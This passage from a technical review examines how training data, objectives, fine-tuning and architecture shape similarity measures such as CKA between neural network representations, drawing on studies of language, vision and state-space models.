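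The figures support that ranking only weakly. The figure for labels comes from one synthetic dataset and one network design, while the other two are averages over several datasets and designs. The changes also weren't comparable in size, because the labels ranged from unrelated to identical but the examples always came from the same source.

Mutual information also measures how predictable CKA is rather than how much it changes. A noiseless rise from 0.80 to 0.81 would score higher than a noisy rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The direction of the change doesn't affect it either, so a steady fall, like those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, scores as high as a steady rise. Its maximum also depends on the number of overlap levels, increasing from log 3 (1.10) for three equally common levels to log 6 (1.79) for six. Comparing the actual changes in CKA on one dataset would be more informative.

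### One language model, five kinds of text

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) changed the training data much more. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using five seeds for each of five collections of text. The first three collections were simple English stories, Python files and functions in the programming language C. The other two were the same C functions compiled into assembly language and into machine code, written out as text. All the models used the same tokenizer, which splits text into units.

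Every model then processed the same 243 English sentences from a brain-imaging study. The table gives the average linear CKA between seeds over the last eight layers. The chance scores are rough values from the random-pairing formula. They are based on the largest effective dimension in any layer or, for the untrained models, on the effective dimensions of the first and last layers.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Effective dimension | Chance CKA |
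|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 | 26 | 0.11 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.81 | 30 | 0.12 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 | 0.17 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 | 0.08 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 62–83 | 0.26–0.34 |

Models trained on different text had less similar representations. CKA was 0.50 between Python and C models, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 within each language. It was 0.23 between Python and machine code models. The gap between English and code models grew with depth. In the first layer, an English model's CKA with a code model was only 0.06 lower than with another English model, but from the fifth layer on it was about 0.4 lower.

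The two untrained models had a similarity score of 0.67, higher than models trained on any two kinds of code. Part of that score is due to chance, because untrained models spread the sentences over many more dimensions. The rest presumably comes from the architecture, tokenizer and sentences that the two models shared. Training on different text reduced the similarity, much as training on different tasks did in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

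Models trained on C and assembly were the most similar code pair, at 0.62. The machine-code models were less similar to both, even though all three kinds of model learned from the same functions. Shared content may help explain the match between C and assembly, but it was evidently not enough to produce as close a match with machine code, whose surface form is so different.

Only the English models were trained on text like these sentences. The machine-code collection contained just 1% of the distinct words in them, and its models represented all 243 sentences along about three effective dimensions. Their high agreement between seeds may therefore reflect a crude response to unfamiliar text, and the experiment doesn't show how similar the code models would look on code. The models also differed in how much their training data was repeated, since the Python models went through their text almost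 seven times and the assembly models went through only about a third of theirs, once. Models trained on different human languages would be a less extreme comparison, and researchers have mostly studied those by fitting maps between them.

### One world, several tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained six-layer transformers on different types of question about the same 5,075 cities, whose map positions stayed fixed. Each transformer learned one type, such as finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another. The training data identified each city only by an arbitrary number and never gave its position.

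A simple linear readout could recover city positions from most of these networks, but their geometries differed. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48 in layer 5. Networks trained on the same task from different seeds varied considerably, so not every difference between tasks can be attributed to the task, though the distance networks stood out clearly.

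Training on two tasks made the networks' representations much more similar. Every pair of two-task networks had a CKA above 0.84, even when the two shared no task, and networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89. Adding a third task barely raised CKA in layers 4 to 6, where the average stayed near 0.85. Park takes this as partial support for a proposal by Huh and colleagues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

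Another possible explanation is that the two-task networks saw twice as many different examples. Each task had a million training examples, and every network trained on 42 million in total, counting repeats, so a one-task network saw each example 42 times and a two-task network saw each one 21 times. Park argues that data quantity can't be the whole cause, because the one-task networks also reached high accuracy. Training a one-task network on two million different examples would test this explanation more directly.

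This convergence was measured only on cities from the training data. The prompts differed slightly because the city's number came after the word for the network's task, such as distance or angle. Park found that the choice of task word had a negligible effect.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) tests whether networks trained on related tasks also have more similar representations. Its networks learned properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Mean CKA was 0.138 for networks trained on mathematically related properties and 0.090 for other pairs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). When each network instead learned four properties, with none shared between the two networks compared, CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs between the two sets, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four. So related tasks can increase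 similarity a little, but increasing the number of related pairs did not reliably increase it further.

### Changing only the objective

In Park's networks, each new task also brought new text. A cleaner comparison keeps the training examples and changes only the objective.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, changed the training task for a language model that reads text in both directions. They continued training two versions of the same trained model on the same French medical text, with the same amount of computation. One version filled in hidden words throughout. The other spent most of its training predicting the next word, which also meant hiding all later words from it, and then returned to filling in hidden words.

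On 500 clinical texts kept out of training, the two versions had an average CKA of 0.435. Two fill-in models that differed only in random aspects of training, such as which words were hidden, had a CKA of 0.503, so the 0.435 is not by itself evidence of a large effect.

The objective's effect was concentrated in the first eight of 22 layers, where 1 − CKA was 5 to 44 times as large between networks trained on different objectives as between networks trained from different seeds. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was close to 1. A small difference can produce a large ratio when the value between seeds is close to zero. If the first eight layers account for the whole gap in the averages, CKA there was about 0.19 lower between objectives than between seeds.

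Those early changes affected performance. The version trained for a time on next-word prediction averaged 61.6% across eight medical language tasks, compared with 58.9% for the other version. Freezing the first eight layers during the next-word phase lowered the average to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%.

Some training objectives that are described differently can produce similar hidden states. Contrastive learning on images usually trains a network, without labels, to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and to push all other images away. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared this with a supervised version that uses labels only to avoid pushing away images of the same class. They trained ResNet-50 image networks on several datasets, using the same initial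 weights, batches and image alterations for both versions. The networks' weights moved far apart, but their hidden states remained similar in CKA. The label-free network was closer to this supervised version than to networks trained with ordinary classification or standard supervised contrastive learning.

The number of classes explains why. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one in 1,000 of the other images shares a given image's class, so the two objectives treat almost every pair identically. With ten classes, about one in ten does. Luthra and colleagues prove a lower limit on CKA that rises with the number of classes. But the limit also contains a factor of e^(2/t), where t is the temperature, which grows from 55 at t = 0.5 to about 485 million at t = 0.1. The proof therefore guarantees very little at low temperatures, where the measured similarity is better evidence. Sharing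 the initial weights and batches probably also raised the similarity, so independently trained networks might agree less.

*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined which training objective gives the most repeatable geometry. It trained pairs of vision transformers with the same objective but different views of the same scenes, then fitted a linear map from one network to the other and measured R² on new image pairs not used for the fit. These pairs came from the same datasets as the training images, either everyday photographs from ImageNet or pictures of toys from smallNORB. The paper's own method, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is an objective despite its name. It trains a network to predict the hidden state of a covered part of an image from the visible part.

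| Objective | R², ImageNet | R², smallNORB |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA: predict hidden states of covered parts | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| SimCLR: contrastive | 0.437 | 0.678 |
| MAE: reconstruct covered pixels | 0.409 | 0.882 |
| MoCo v3: contrastive | 0.358 | 0.987 |
| DINO: match a slowly updated copy of the network | 0.283 | 0.811 |
| iBOT: the same, with covered parts | 0.283 | 0.851 |

JEPA was the most repeatable on ImageNet, but MoCo v3 was clearly ahead on smallNORB, so the ranking depends on the data. The ImageNet results also warrant caution because DINO and iBOT have identical values on all four measures, and JEPA's R² is 0.873 in one table and 0.489 in another, with no explanation for the difference. A high R² doesn't mean that distances match, because a linear map can undo stretching.

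The smallNORB baseline is also high. When the researchers scrambled all the pixels, JEPA's R² fell from 0.891 to 0.616. Networks could still predict much of each other's hidden states without any normal image structure, although the researchers describe the drop as a collapse. SimCLR's score on intact images was only slightly higher than JEPA's on scrambled ones.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on new data, so every version starts with the same geometry. Studies usually find that the later layers change most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found this in four language models on every task tested. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), the later layers changed more sharply when networks learned to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from healthy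 ageing than when they learned to detect mild cognitive impairment.

How much further training changes a network's representations depends on both the task and the data. *SliceFine* (2025) varied how many weights fine-tuning could adjust. As that number increased, the last layer's CKA with the original stayed high for two paraphrase-recognition tasks but fell for judging film reviews and judging grammar. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) continued training the language model Llama-3-8B on different text collections, and scientific papers changed the final layer the most.

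Most of these comparisons are with the starting network, which makes the pattern across layers hard to interpret. Touchent and de la Clergerie also found large changes in middle and later layers, but two models trained on the same objective with different seeds differed just as much in those layers. In other studies that don't compare seeds, some of the late change could be random variation between training runs rather than an effect of the particular task.

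The same networks can look nearly identical or very different depending on the text used to compare them. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model to translate different languages. At layer 36, CKA between the copies was often above 0.95 on the source side of the translation, but in some cases it fell below 0.20 on the target side.

The choice of measure can also limit what an experiment shows about geometry. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied robot-control models that turn images and instructions into actions. It reports that switching from discrete to continuous actions altered late layers more than fine-tuning on different sets of tasks did. But it measured the change by the angle between the two models' average hidden states. Centring removes this average before CKA or Procrustes is calculated, so the result provides little evidence about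 the distances between hidden states for different inputs.

Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A position readout fitted to the original cities misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning data included distance questions as when it did not. This problem did not arise when the invented cities were in the training data from the start. A network can thus have a well-organised geometry for its original cities and still place new ones outside it, which measurements on the original cities alone can miss.

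### What a fixed architecture leaves open

If networks with the same architecture differ by more than the variation between seeds, architecture alone does not determine their geometry. Parra's Python and C models have the same architecture, but the CKA between them is 0.50, well below the agreement within either group.

Comparing GPT-2 models trained on different text doesn't show whether data matters more than architecture. We would also need a different kind of network trained on the same Python files. If its CKA with the Python GPT-2 models were 0.65, changing the text would have mattered more than changing the network, and if it were 0.30, the reverse would be true. We would have to run both networks on the same sentences and compute separate chance baselines because their widths differ.

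The effect of a task may also depend on the network's architecture. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained model, and how easy a feature is to read at that stage can depend on the architecture. Park suggests that the distance task's unusual geometry may come from combining that task with a transformer. With a different architecture, distance might be no harder to fit in with the other tasks than angle or direction.

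## Experiments that change the architecture

Isolating the effect of architecture requires training different kinds of network on the same examples for the same task, with several random seeds of each kind as a baseline. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

### Recurrent networks and transformers on small tasks

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest. It compares two-layer LSTMs, GRUs and transformers of matched capacity. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use learned gates to control what enters and leaves a running memory. A transformer uses attention, which lets each position draw directly on other positions. All three learned the same five synthetic tasks, covering modular arithmetic, formal languages and the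 recall of stored pairs. Each CKA score is an average over eight seeds.

One task, Dyck-2, uses strings with two kinds of brackets that must close in the right order, so ([]) is valid and ([)] is not. A network must track which brackets are open and the order in which they opened. On Dyck-2, the study reports a convergence index of 0.90 between LSTMs and GRUs, but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The index is normalised, presumably so that 1 means two architectures agree as closely as two seeds of the same architecture. In that case, if two seeds had a CKA of 0.8, the LSTM and GRU would have a CKA of 0.72 with each other and 0.44 to 0.54 with the transformer.

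Switching between recurrent designs therefore changed the geometry only slightly more than changing the random seed did, while switching to a transformer changed it a lot. But the transformer also performed substantially worse than the recurrent networks under the fixed training procedure, so some of the difference in geometry may reflect how well each network learned the task. Training the transformer until it matched the recurrent networks' accuracy would show how much.

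CKA between architectures stayed moderate even where all the models performed near chance. These networks had no shared solution, so something else must have made their geometries similar. Suppose two failing networks encode only the most recent bracket, not the nesting. Both will sort the strings into the same four groups, one for each bracket symbol, and their CKA will be high. Successful networks may share that grouping too, so a moderate CKA between them isn't evidence that they solve the task in the same way. The CKA between failing networks on the same strings is therefore a more demanding baseline than random pairing, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

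### State-space models and transformers

State-space models such as Mamba are an alternative to transformers for language. Like recurrent networks, they compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer's attention can access every earlier token. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the two architectures through the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The main comparison is between Mamba-1.4B and the transformer Pythia-1.4B.

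Ben-Artzy and Schwartz justify pairing Mamba with Pythia by their shared tokenizer and don't discuss training data. The data also match, since both models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, for about 300 billion tokens. A second pair, Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B, is less well matched because FalconMamba trained on several times as much text.

On about 500,000 tokens of educational web text, the transformers concentrated much of their variance in a single direction, while the state-space models spread it far more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba (state-space) layers, the share of variance in the largest direction rose after each attention layer and fell again over the Mamba layers that followed. These layers were trained together on the same data and objective, so the alternation is strong evidence that attention itself produces the dominant direction.

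A direction that dominates in one model but not the other strongly affects linear CKA, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whiten the hidden states first. They estimate each layer's covariance matrix Σ from 10,000 tokens of general text, then multiply the hidden states by Σ^(−1/2) so that every direction has the same variance on general text. On such text, CKA then nearly equals the mean squared canonical correlation, a measure that did little better than guessing in the 2019 layer-matching test.

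They also measured CKA within single factual relations, such as a person's occupation or a place's continent. The inputs were Wikipedia sentences stating the fact, and they took the hidden state at the last token of the answer. They whitened these states with the Σ from general text, because whitening each relation separately would have made every relation's cloud equally round and erased the structure they wanted to compare.

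Whitened CKA between Mamba and Pythia was much higher within relations than on general text. Whitening didn't create this gap, since unwhitened CKA between the best-matching layers also averaged 0.78 within relations and 0.52 on general text.

The number of inputs may account for part of the gap in the whitened scores. The general sample had about 10,000 tokens, but each relation has at most 1,000 distinct facts. With 2,048 units per layer in both models, random pairing would give a CKA of about 0.2 for 10,000 inputs and 0.67 for 1,000 if the whitened clouds varied equally in every direction. Real relations surely occupy fewer directions, which would lower these chance scores. The unwhitened scores of 0.78 and 0.52 are less likely to be inflated by chance, because Pythia's dominant direction keeps the chance score low without whitening. Repeated answers could still raise them. There are only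 a handful of continents, so any two models that each give "Europe" a similar state wherever it occurs will group the sentences in the same way.

Image models show the opposite pattern. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that restricting the pictures to dog breeds exposed differences between architectures, because it removed the broad categories that all competent classifiers agree on. In the language experiment, the models still had to tell different answers apart within a narrower topic. Narrowing the inputs can therefore raise or lower the similarity between architectures, depending on whether the remaining inputs keep the distinctions that the architectures share.

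Mamba and Pythia also agreed closely on the ten nearest neighbours of individual tokens at corresponding depths. This comparison uses only one seed of each model, but Pythia's saved checkpoints offer a rough substitute for a second. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of its training, Pythia was already as similar to Mamba as it was to its own finished version. The distribution of variance across directions took about 25% of training to settle.

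The uneven variance seems to have little to do with the information the models encode. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed hidden states through a bottleneck and fed the reconstructions back in, Mamba's and Pythia's predictions deteriorated at similar rates, except at Mamba's last layer. Deleting the largest principal components also made facts harder to decode at similar rates in both models, so Pythia's dominant direction did not hold a disproportionate share of them. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) likewise found that most features extracted by sparse autoencoders were similar in Mamba and transformers. Such feature comparisons complement CKA, which cannot identify the tokens or concepts behind a match, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) points out.

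### Width, depth and a few dominant images

Earlier work changed the size of a network but kept its basic design. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths on the same image datasets, using ten seeds per configuration for the similarity analysis. They used debiased CKA, so the similarity that wide layers show by chance wasn't a serious problem.

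In the larger networks, long runs of consecutive layers had nearly the same geometry, which appeared as a bright square in a table of CKA scores. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. Wide and deep networks resembled each other at the same proportional depth, except inside the blocks, where even two networks with the same architecture but different seeds were highly dissimilar. A researcher who compared a wide network with a deep one, without also comparing seeds, could easily have attributed the differences inside the blocks to architecture.

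When the researchers cut the amount of training data, narrower networks developed blocks too, so the blocks didn't depend on a network's absolute size. The layers in a block shared one principal component that accounted for most of their variance, and removing it nearly eliminated the block. Linear CKA between two such layers is therefore close to the squared cosine between their largest components, and the other components barely affect it.

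In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced that component to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in the same network trained from another seed. A plain blue picture activated the first network's layers even more strongly, while a plain white one had much less effect. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the evaluation removed the block in all three seeds tested, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

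Here, CKA's sensitivity to outliers affects results for ordinary networks. The large activations are real, but they occur on a minority of images and reflect a simple feature such as background colour. The finding that big networks have "unique" representations is therefore weak evidence about how they arrange the other 90% of images. Penalising the largest principal component during training eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy, and networks trained this way were more alike across seeds.

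Architecture still affected behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 narrow 62-layer networks with 100 double-width 14-layer networks. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their errors differed much more than those of two groups of 62-layer networks with different seeds. The experiment properly compares the effect of architecture with that of seed, but it measures outputs rather than distances between hidden states.

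*FlowGenesis* (2026) reports both comparisons for the hidden states of networks that adjust their own size during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, CKA was 0.870 to 0.906 between networks that started at the same size with different seeds, and 0.883 to 0.893 between networks that started at different sizes. But the networks approached similar final sizes regardless of starting size, so their architectures differed little by the end of training. Hermann and Lampinen's two designs stayed different throughout, so their finding that architecture had only a small effect with synthetic pictures is more informative.

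### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison of very different architectures. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, combines information from neighbouring pixels first and from increasingly large areas in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and attention can connect distant patches from the first layer. Most of the models learned to classify images from the same dataset, JFT-300M, so their data and task were matched.

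The two architectures reached similar geometries at different depths.

| ResNet layers | Most similar vision transformer layers |
|---|---|
| Lower half | Lowest quarter, approximately |
| Upper half | The next third, approximately |
| No close match | Final third, approximately |

Comparing layers at the same relative depth, as one can with wide and deep ResNets, would therefore understate the similarity here. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the transformer's last layers lack a counterpart because they mainly process an extra "class token", which collects information for the final answer and has no equivalent in a ResNet.

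To find the cause of the differences in the early layers, they also split the transformer's first attention layer into groups of heads, the units that each compute attention separately, and ordered the groups by how far across the image they attended. Heads that attended to nearby patches were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and CKA fell steadily as the distance grew. Attending to distant patches, which early convolutional layers can't do, was therefore associated with a different geometry.

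In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers without skip connections (also called residual connections) in one block. The early and late layers of a vision transformer are normally quite similar, but in these models the layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Since the rest of the design stayed the same, this is among the clearest demonstrations that an architectural choice can determine geometry. However, the result concerns how layers within one network relate, and removing the connections from a middle block also lowered performance by 4%.

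The effect of architecture depended on how much data the networks had. In vision transformers trained with JFT-300M, some early attention heads learned to focus on nearby patches. The larger transformers didn't learn this when trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller, and they performed much worse. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) found that on small datasets a vision transformer could need more layers to reach the same geometry as a ResNet. A convolutional network has local processing built in, while a transformer has to learn it, so more data can make the two more alike. Raghu and colleagues don't report how much their matched layers varied between seeds, so the size of the architectural gap is uncertain.

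Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, go further and call architectural family the primary predictor of similarity. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers formed one cluster under both CKA and Procrustes, and convolutional networks formed a looser one. But these were mostly released models with different training data and objectives. The transformers also shared more than attention, since they included the image model CLIP and the vision component of LLaVA, which is itself a CLIP model. The convolutional group included untrained networks and ones trained on CIFAR-10, which may explain why it was looser. In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the most similar models under CKA were those with the lowest capacity, which doesn't fit an account based on family.

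### What random weights already give

If two untrained networks have similar geometries, training can't be the reason. Comparing untrained networks therefore isolates the effect of architecture better than any other test, although the evaluation inputs can still make the geometries similar.

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 questions. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The average overlap among five nearest neighbours was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Random pairing would give an overlap of about 0.006 regardless of the models' widths, so both overlaps are far above chance. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the convergence between language models comes from their architecture.

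That conclusion goes too far, because all 14 models are transformers, so the architecture hardly varied. The questions may matter more than the architecture. An untrained transformer assigns each token a random vector, and in a space with thousands of dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Its attention then averages them almost evenly. The inner product between two questions' hidden states therefore roughly measures how many tokens the questions share, and it is similar for any set of random vectors. The 800 questions came from four tests with different formats, so even a rough count of shared words would separate them into groups. If untrained state-space models matched untrained transformers as well as untrained transformers match each other, the inputs would be the better explanation. The inputs may also explain the high score between untrained models in Parra's study of five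 kinds of text.

By contrast, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models were 30 to 100 times as aligned as their untrained counterparts. On a measure with a maximum of 1, the untrained score would have to be 0.033 or lower, so the choice of models, inputs and measure evidently has a large effect on the result. Even when two untrained networks are similar, training may not preserve their geometry. Trained networks did not keep that geometry in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, and they kept part of it in Hermann and Lampinen's.

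Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared small convolutional networks, both untrained and trained, with brain scans of three people who had seen the same 720 photographs as the networks. Leutenegger correlated each network's dissimilarity table with each person's. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, untrained networks scored 0.053 and conventionally trained ones 0.022. In an area that responds to objects, untrained networks scored −0.003 and conventionally trained ones 0.008.

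Brain alignment is only indirect evidence about the networks' geometry, because it compares each network with the brain and never with another network. Correlations this low hardly limit how similar or different two networks could be. If one network's table correlates with the brain's at 0.053 and another's at 0.022, the correlation between the two networks' tables could be anything from −0.997 to 0.999.

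The untrained networks' advantage also depended on how it was measured. It was absent when the pictures had a resolution of 32 pixels, the size used in training, instead of 224. Later in the year, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the advantage to how the original analysis normalised the responses. The table shows the untrained score minus the trained score in V1 for different choices of method and data, including a second collection of scans.

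| Scans | Analysis | Untrained minus trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 720 images | Original method, 224 pixels | +0.030 |
| 3 people, 720 images | Original method, 32 pixels | −0.001 |
| 3 people, 720 images | 224 pixels, each network unit standardised | −0.011 |
| 3 people, 720 images | 224 pixels, average brain response of the session removed | +0.005 |
| 8 people, 515 images | Unnormalised brain responses | +0.116 |
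| 8 people, 515 images | The same, with response strength removed from both tables | −0.009 |

Centring solves a similar problem in CKA. If every picture evokes much the same pattern, only stronger or weaker, the dissimilarities mostly reflect response strength, which in V1 follows the picture's contrast. Response strength dominated the untrained networks' tables more than the trained networks', so the untrained networks matched the brain better as long as the common pattern remained in the data. With the standard normalisation for the second collection, none of 28 analyses favoured untrained networks.

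Leutenegger also tested how well a weighted sum of each network's units could predict the brain responses to new pictures. The trained network predicted them best in both collections, and for all eight people in the second. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. The original score for random weights, 0.053, was also no higher than the 0.054 from a single brightness value per picture.

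## Released models compared across domains

Procrustes and CKA need paired inputs, but a chest scan has no natural counterpart in a set of street photographs, and a Python function has none in a collection of novels. Pairing such items at random would give only a chance score, so neither measure can directly show whether a model arranges scans the same way as photographs.

This problem mostly arises with released models, which companies and laboratories have trained and published. Researchers can test dozens of them on many kinds of input without training anything, but nobody varied the models' architectures, training data and objectives independently.

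### Working without pairs

One solution is to use content that exists in two formats, such as a photograph and its caption, a sentence and its translation, or a function and its written description. Each item then supplies a matching pair of rows. This only works for content that can take both forms, and surface features that translation preserves, such as length or proper names, can raise the score.

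Another solution is to compare directions instead of points, since a layer's hidden states all lie in the same space, whatever the input. We can find the K directions in which the hidden states vary most for photographs and the K for scans, and write them as matrices A and B with perpendicular columns of length 1. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first angle is the smallest between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The mean squared cosine, ‖AᵀB‖²/K, is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

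Its chance level is K/D, where D is the number of units. This is because a random K-dimensional subspace captures on average K/D of the squared length of any vector, including each column of the other basis. For 16 directions in a layer of 768 units, chance is 16/768, or 0.021. Some researchers average the cosines without squaring them, which raises the chance level in this example to about 0.12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages unsquared cosines to compare the subspaces that a Llama model uses in different calendar-like arithmetic tasks. It finds much greater overlap around layers 16 to 20 than in a baseline of 1,000 random pairs of subspaces.

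The overlap between subspaces for different domains depends heavily on how researchers choose the directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) built four-dimensional subspaces from contrasts within each domain, in a model with 5,120 units per layer. The mean squared cosine between the medicine and code subspaces was 0.44 to 0.77, depending on the contrast, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) looked for directions that encode relations in different semantic domains. In Llama3-8B, it found largely separate subspaces, with some overlap between spatial and ordinal relations.

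Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat. Hidden states don't fill their space evenly, so two unrelated sets of text may overlap simply because the layer has a few dominant directions. Comparing two halves of the same domain would give a realistic upper limit on overlap. Even a high overlap only means that both domains vary along the same directions, because it doesn't measure how the points are arranged along them.

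This method also works only within one network, because the units of different networks don't correspond. Researchers can fit a map between two networks on one domain and test it on another, but the map may not transfer. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), when an image category was left out of the fitting set, its similarity scores were largely uncorrelated with its scores when it was included.

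Comparing spectra doesn't require paired inputs or shared units. A spectrum lists the shares of variance along a cloud's principal directions, from largest to smallest. Very different arrangements can have the same spectrum, so a match is weak evidence of similar geometry. A mismatch is more informative because it limits the score that any pairing could give. If the shares are p₁, p₂, … in one domain and q₁, q₂, … in the other, the Procrustes similarity s can't exceed √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …, and linear CKA can't exceed the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For example, if the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 in one domain and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, s can be at most 0.89 and CKA at most 0.78.

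Researchers can also compare models within each domain, where the pairing is easy, and then check whether models that are similar on photographs are also similar on scans.

### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, by Ciernik and colleagues, is the largest study of this last kind discussed here. It covers 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA between every pair of models, which gave a list of 2,016 similarities. They correlated the lists from each pair of datasets.

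The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). At that level, the similarities on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the similarities on another. Correlations were higher between datasets of the same general type. Aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images (retinas and tissue samples) correlated weakly with almost all the other datasets.

The correlation can be high even when similarity changes between domains. If three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on photographs and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on scans, the correlation is 1, although every score has fallen by 0.4. Each model's geometry could also be quite different on scans than on photographs, and the correlation would still be 1 if the models' similarities to one another kept the same pattern.

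Ciernik and colleagues then grouped the models by training objective. Supervised models learn to predict labels, self-supervised models learn from images alone, and image-text models learn to match pictures with captions. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, while those between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, but their similarities were less consistent than those among self-supervised models.

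Architecture made little difference. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, and comparisons between the two types were only slightly less so. Models of similar size were somewhat more consistent than models of different sizes. In plots of model similarity on three of the datasets, the models clustered by objective but not obviously by architecture or size. Sirikova and Chan, by contrast, found clusters by architecture. The larger study is more convincing on this point because it includes both architectures for each objective, although 12 of its 14 image-text models are transformers.

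The evidence that the objective matters is harder to interpret, because models with different objectives were usually also trained on different data. The table shows how many of the 64 models had each objective and training set.

| Objective | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
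| Image-text | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

No image-text model shares a training set category with any supervised model. The low consistency between these two groups could therefore come from the objective, the data or both. Supervised and self-supervised models can be compared on ImageNet-1k, but nine of the 20 self-supervised models are ResNet-50s trained on that dataset. Some of the self-supervised group's consistency may therefore come from their shared architecture and training data rather than their objective.

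The correlation also depends on how much the similarities vary within a group. Suppose the underlying similarities have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each dataset adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected correlation is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the underlying standard deviation is 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the datasets add just as much variation. Image-text models tend to be very similar to one another, which may partly explain their lower consistency.

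A follow-up test compared the wider groups of models with six individual models, one for each combination of three training objectives and two architectures (ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer). All six had their most consistent similarities with the self-supervised group. This is good evidence that architecture and size don't explain the main result, but the six models still differed in training data.

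Another follow-up compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities were more consistent among the networks trained on scenes, so the domain of the training data seems to matter, even though its size had little apparent effect in the main study. But four networks make six pairs, so each of these correlations is based on only six values. The labels also changed, from objects to types of scene.

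Two other surveys of vision models support some of these findings. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely the dimensions found in each of 162 models recurred in the others. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only models from other architecture families, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals, so most of the shared structure wasn't specific to one family. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) studied classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to images. Several similarity measures gave much the same result on any one dataset, but the result differed between datasets.

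### The claim of a shared substrate

*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that the 16 main directions of variation in modern vision models form the same geometric object across very different kinds of image. The evidence doesn't support this, partly because the score measures something else and partly because one of the checks contains an error.

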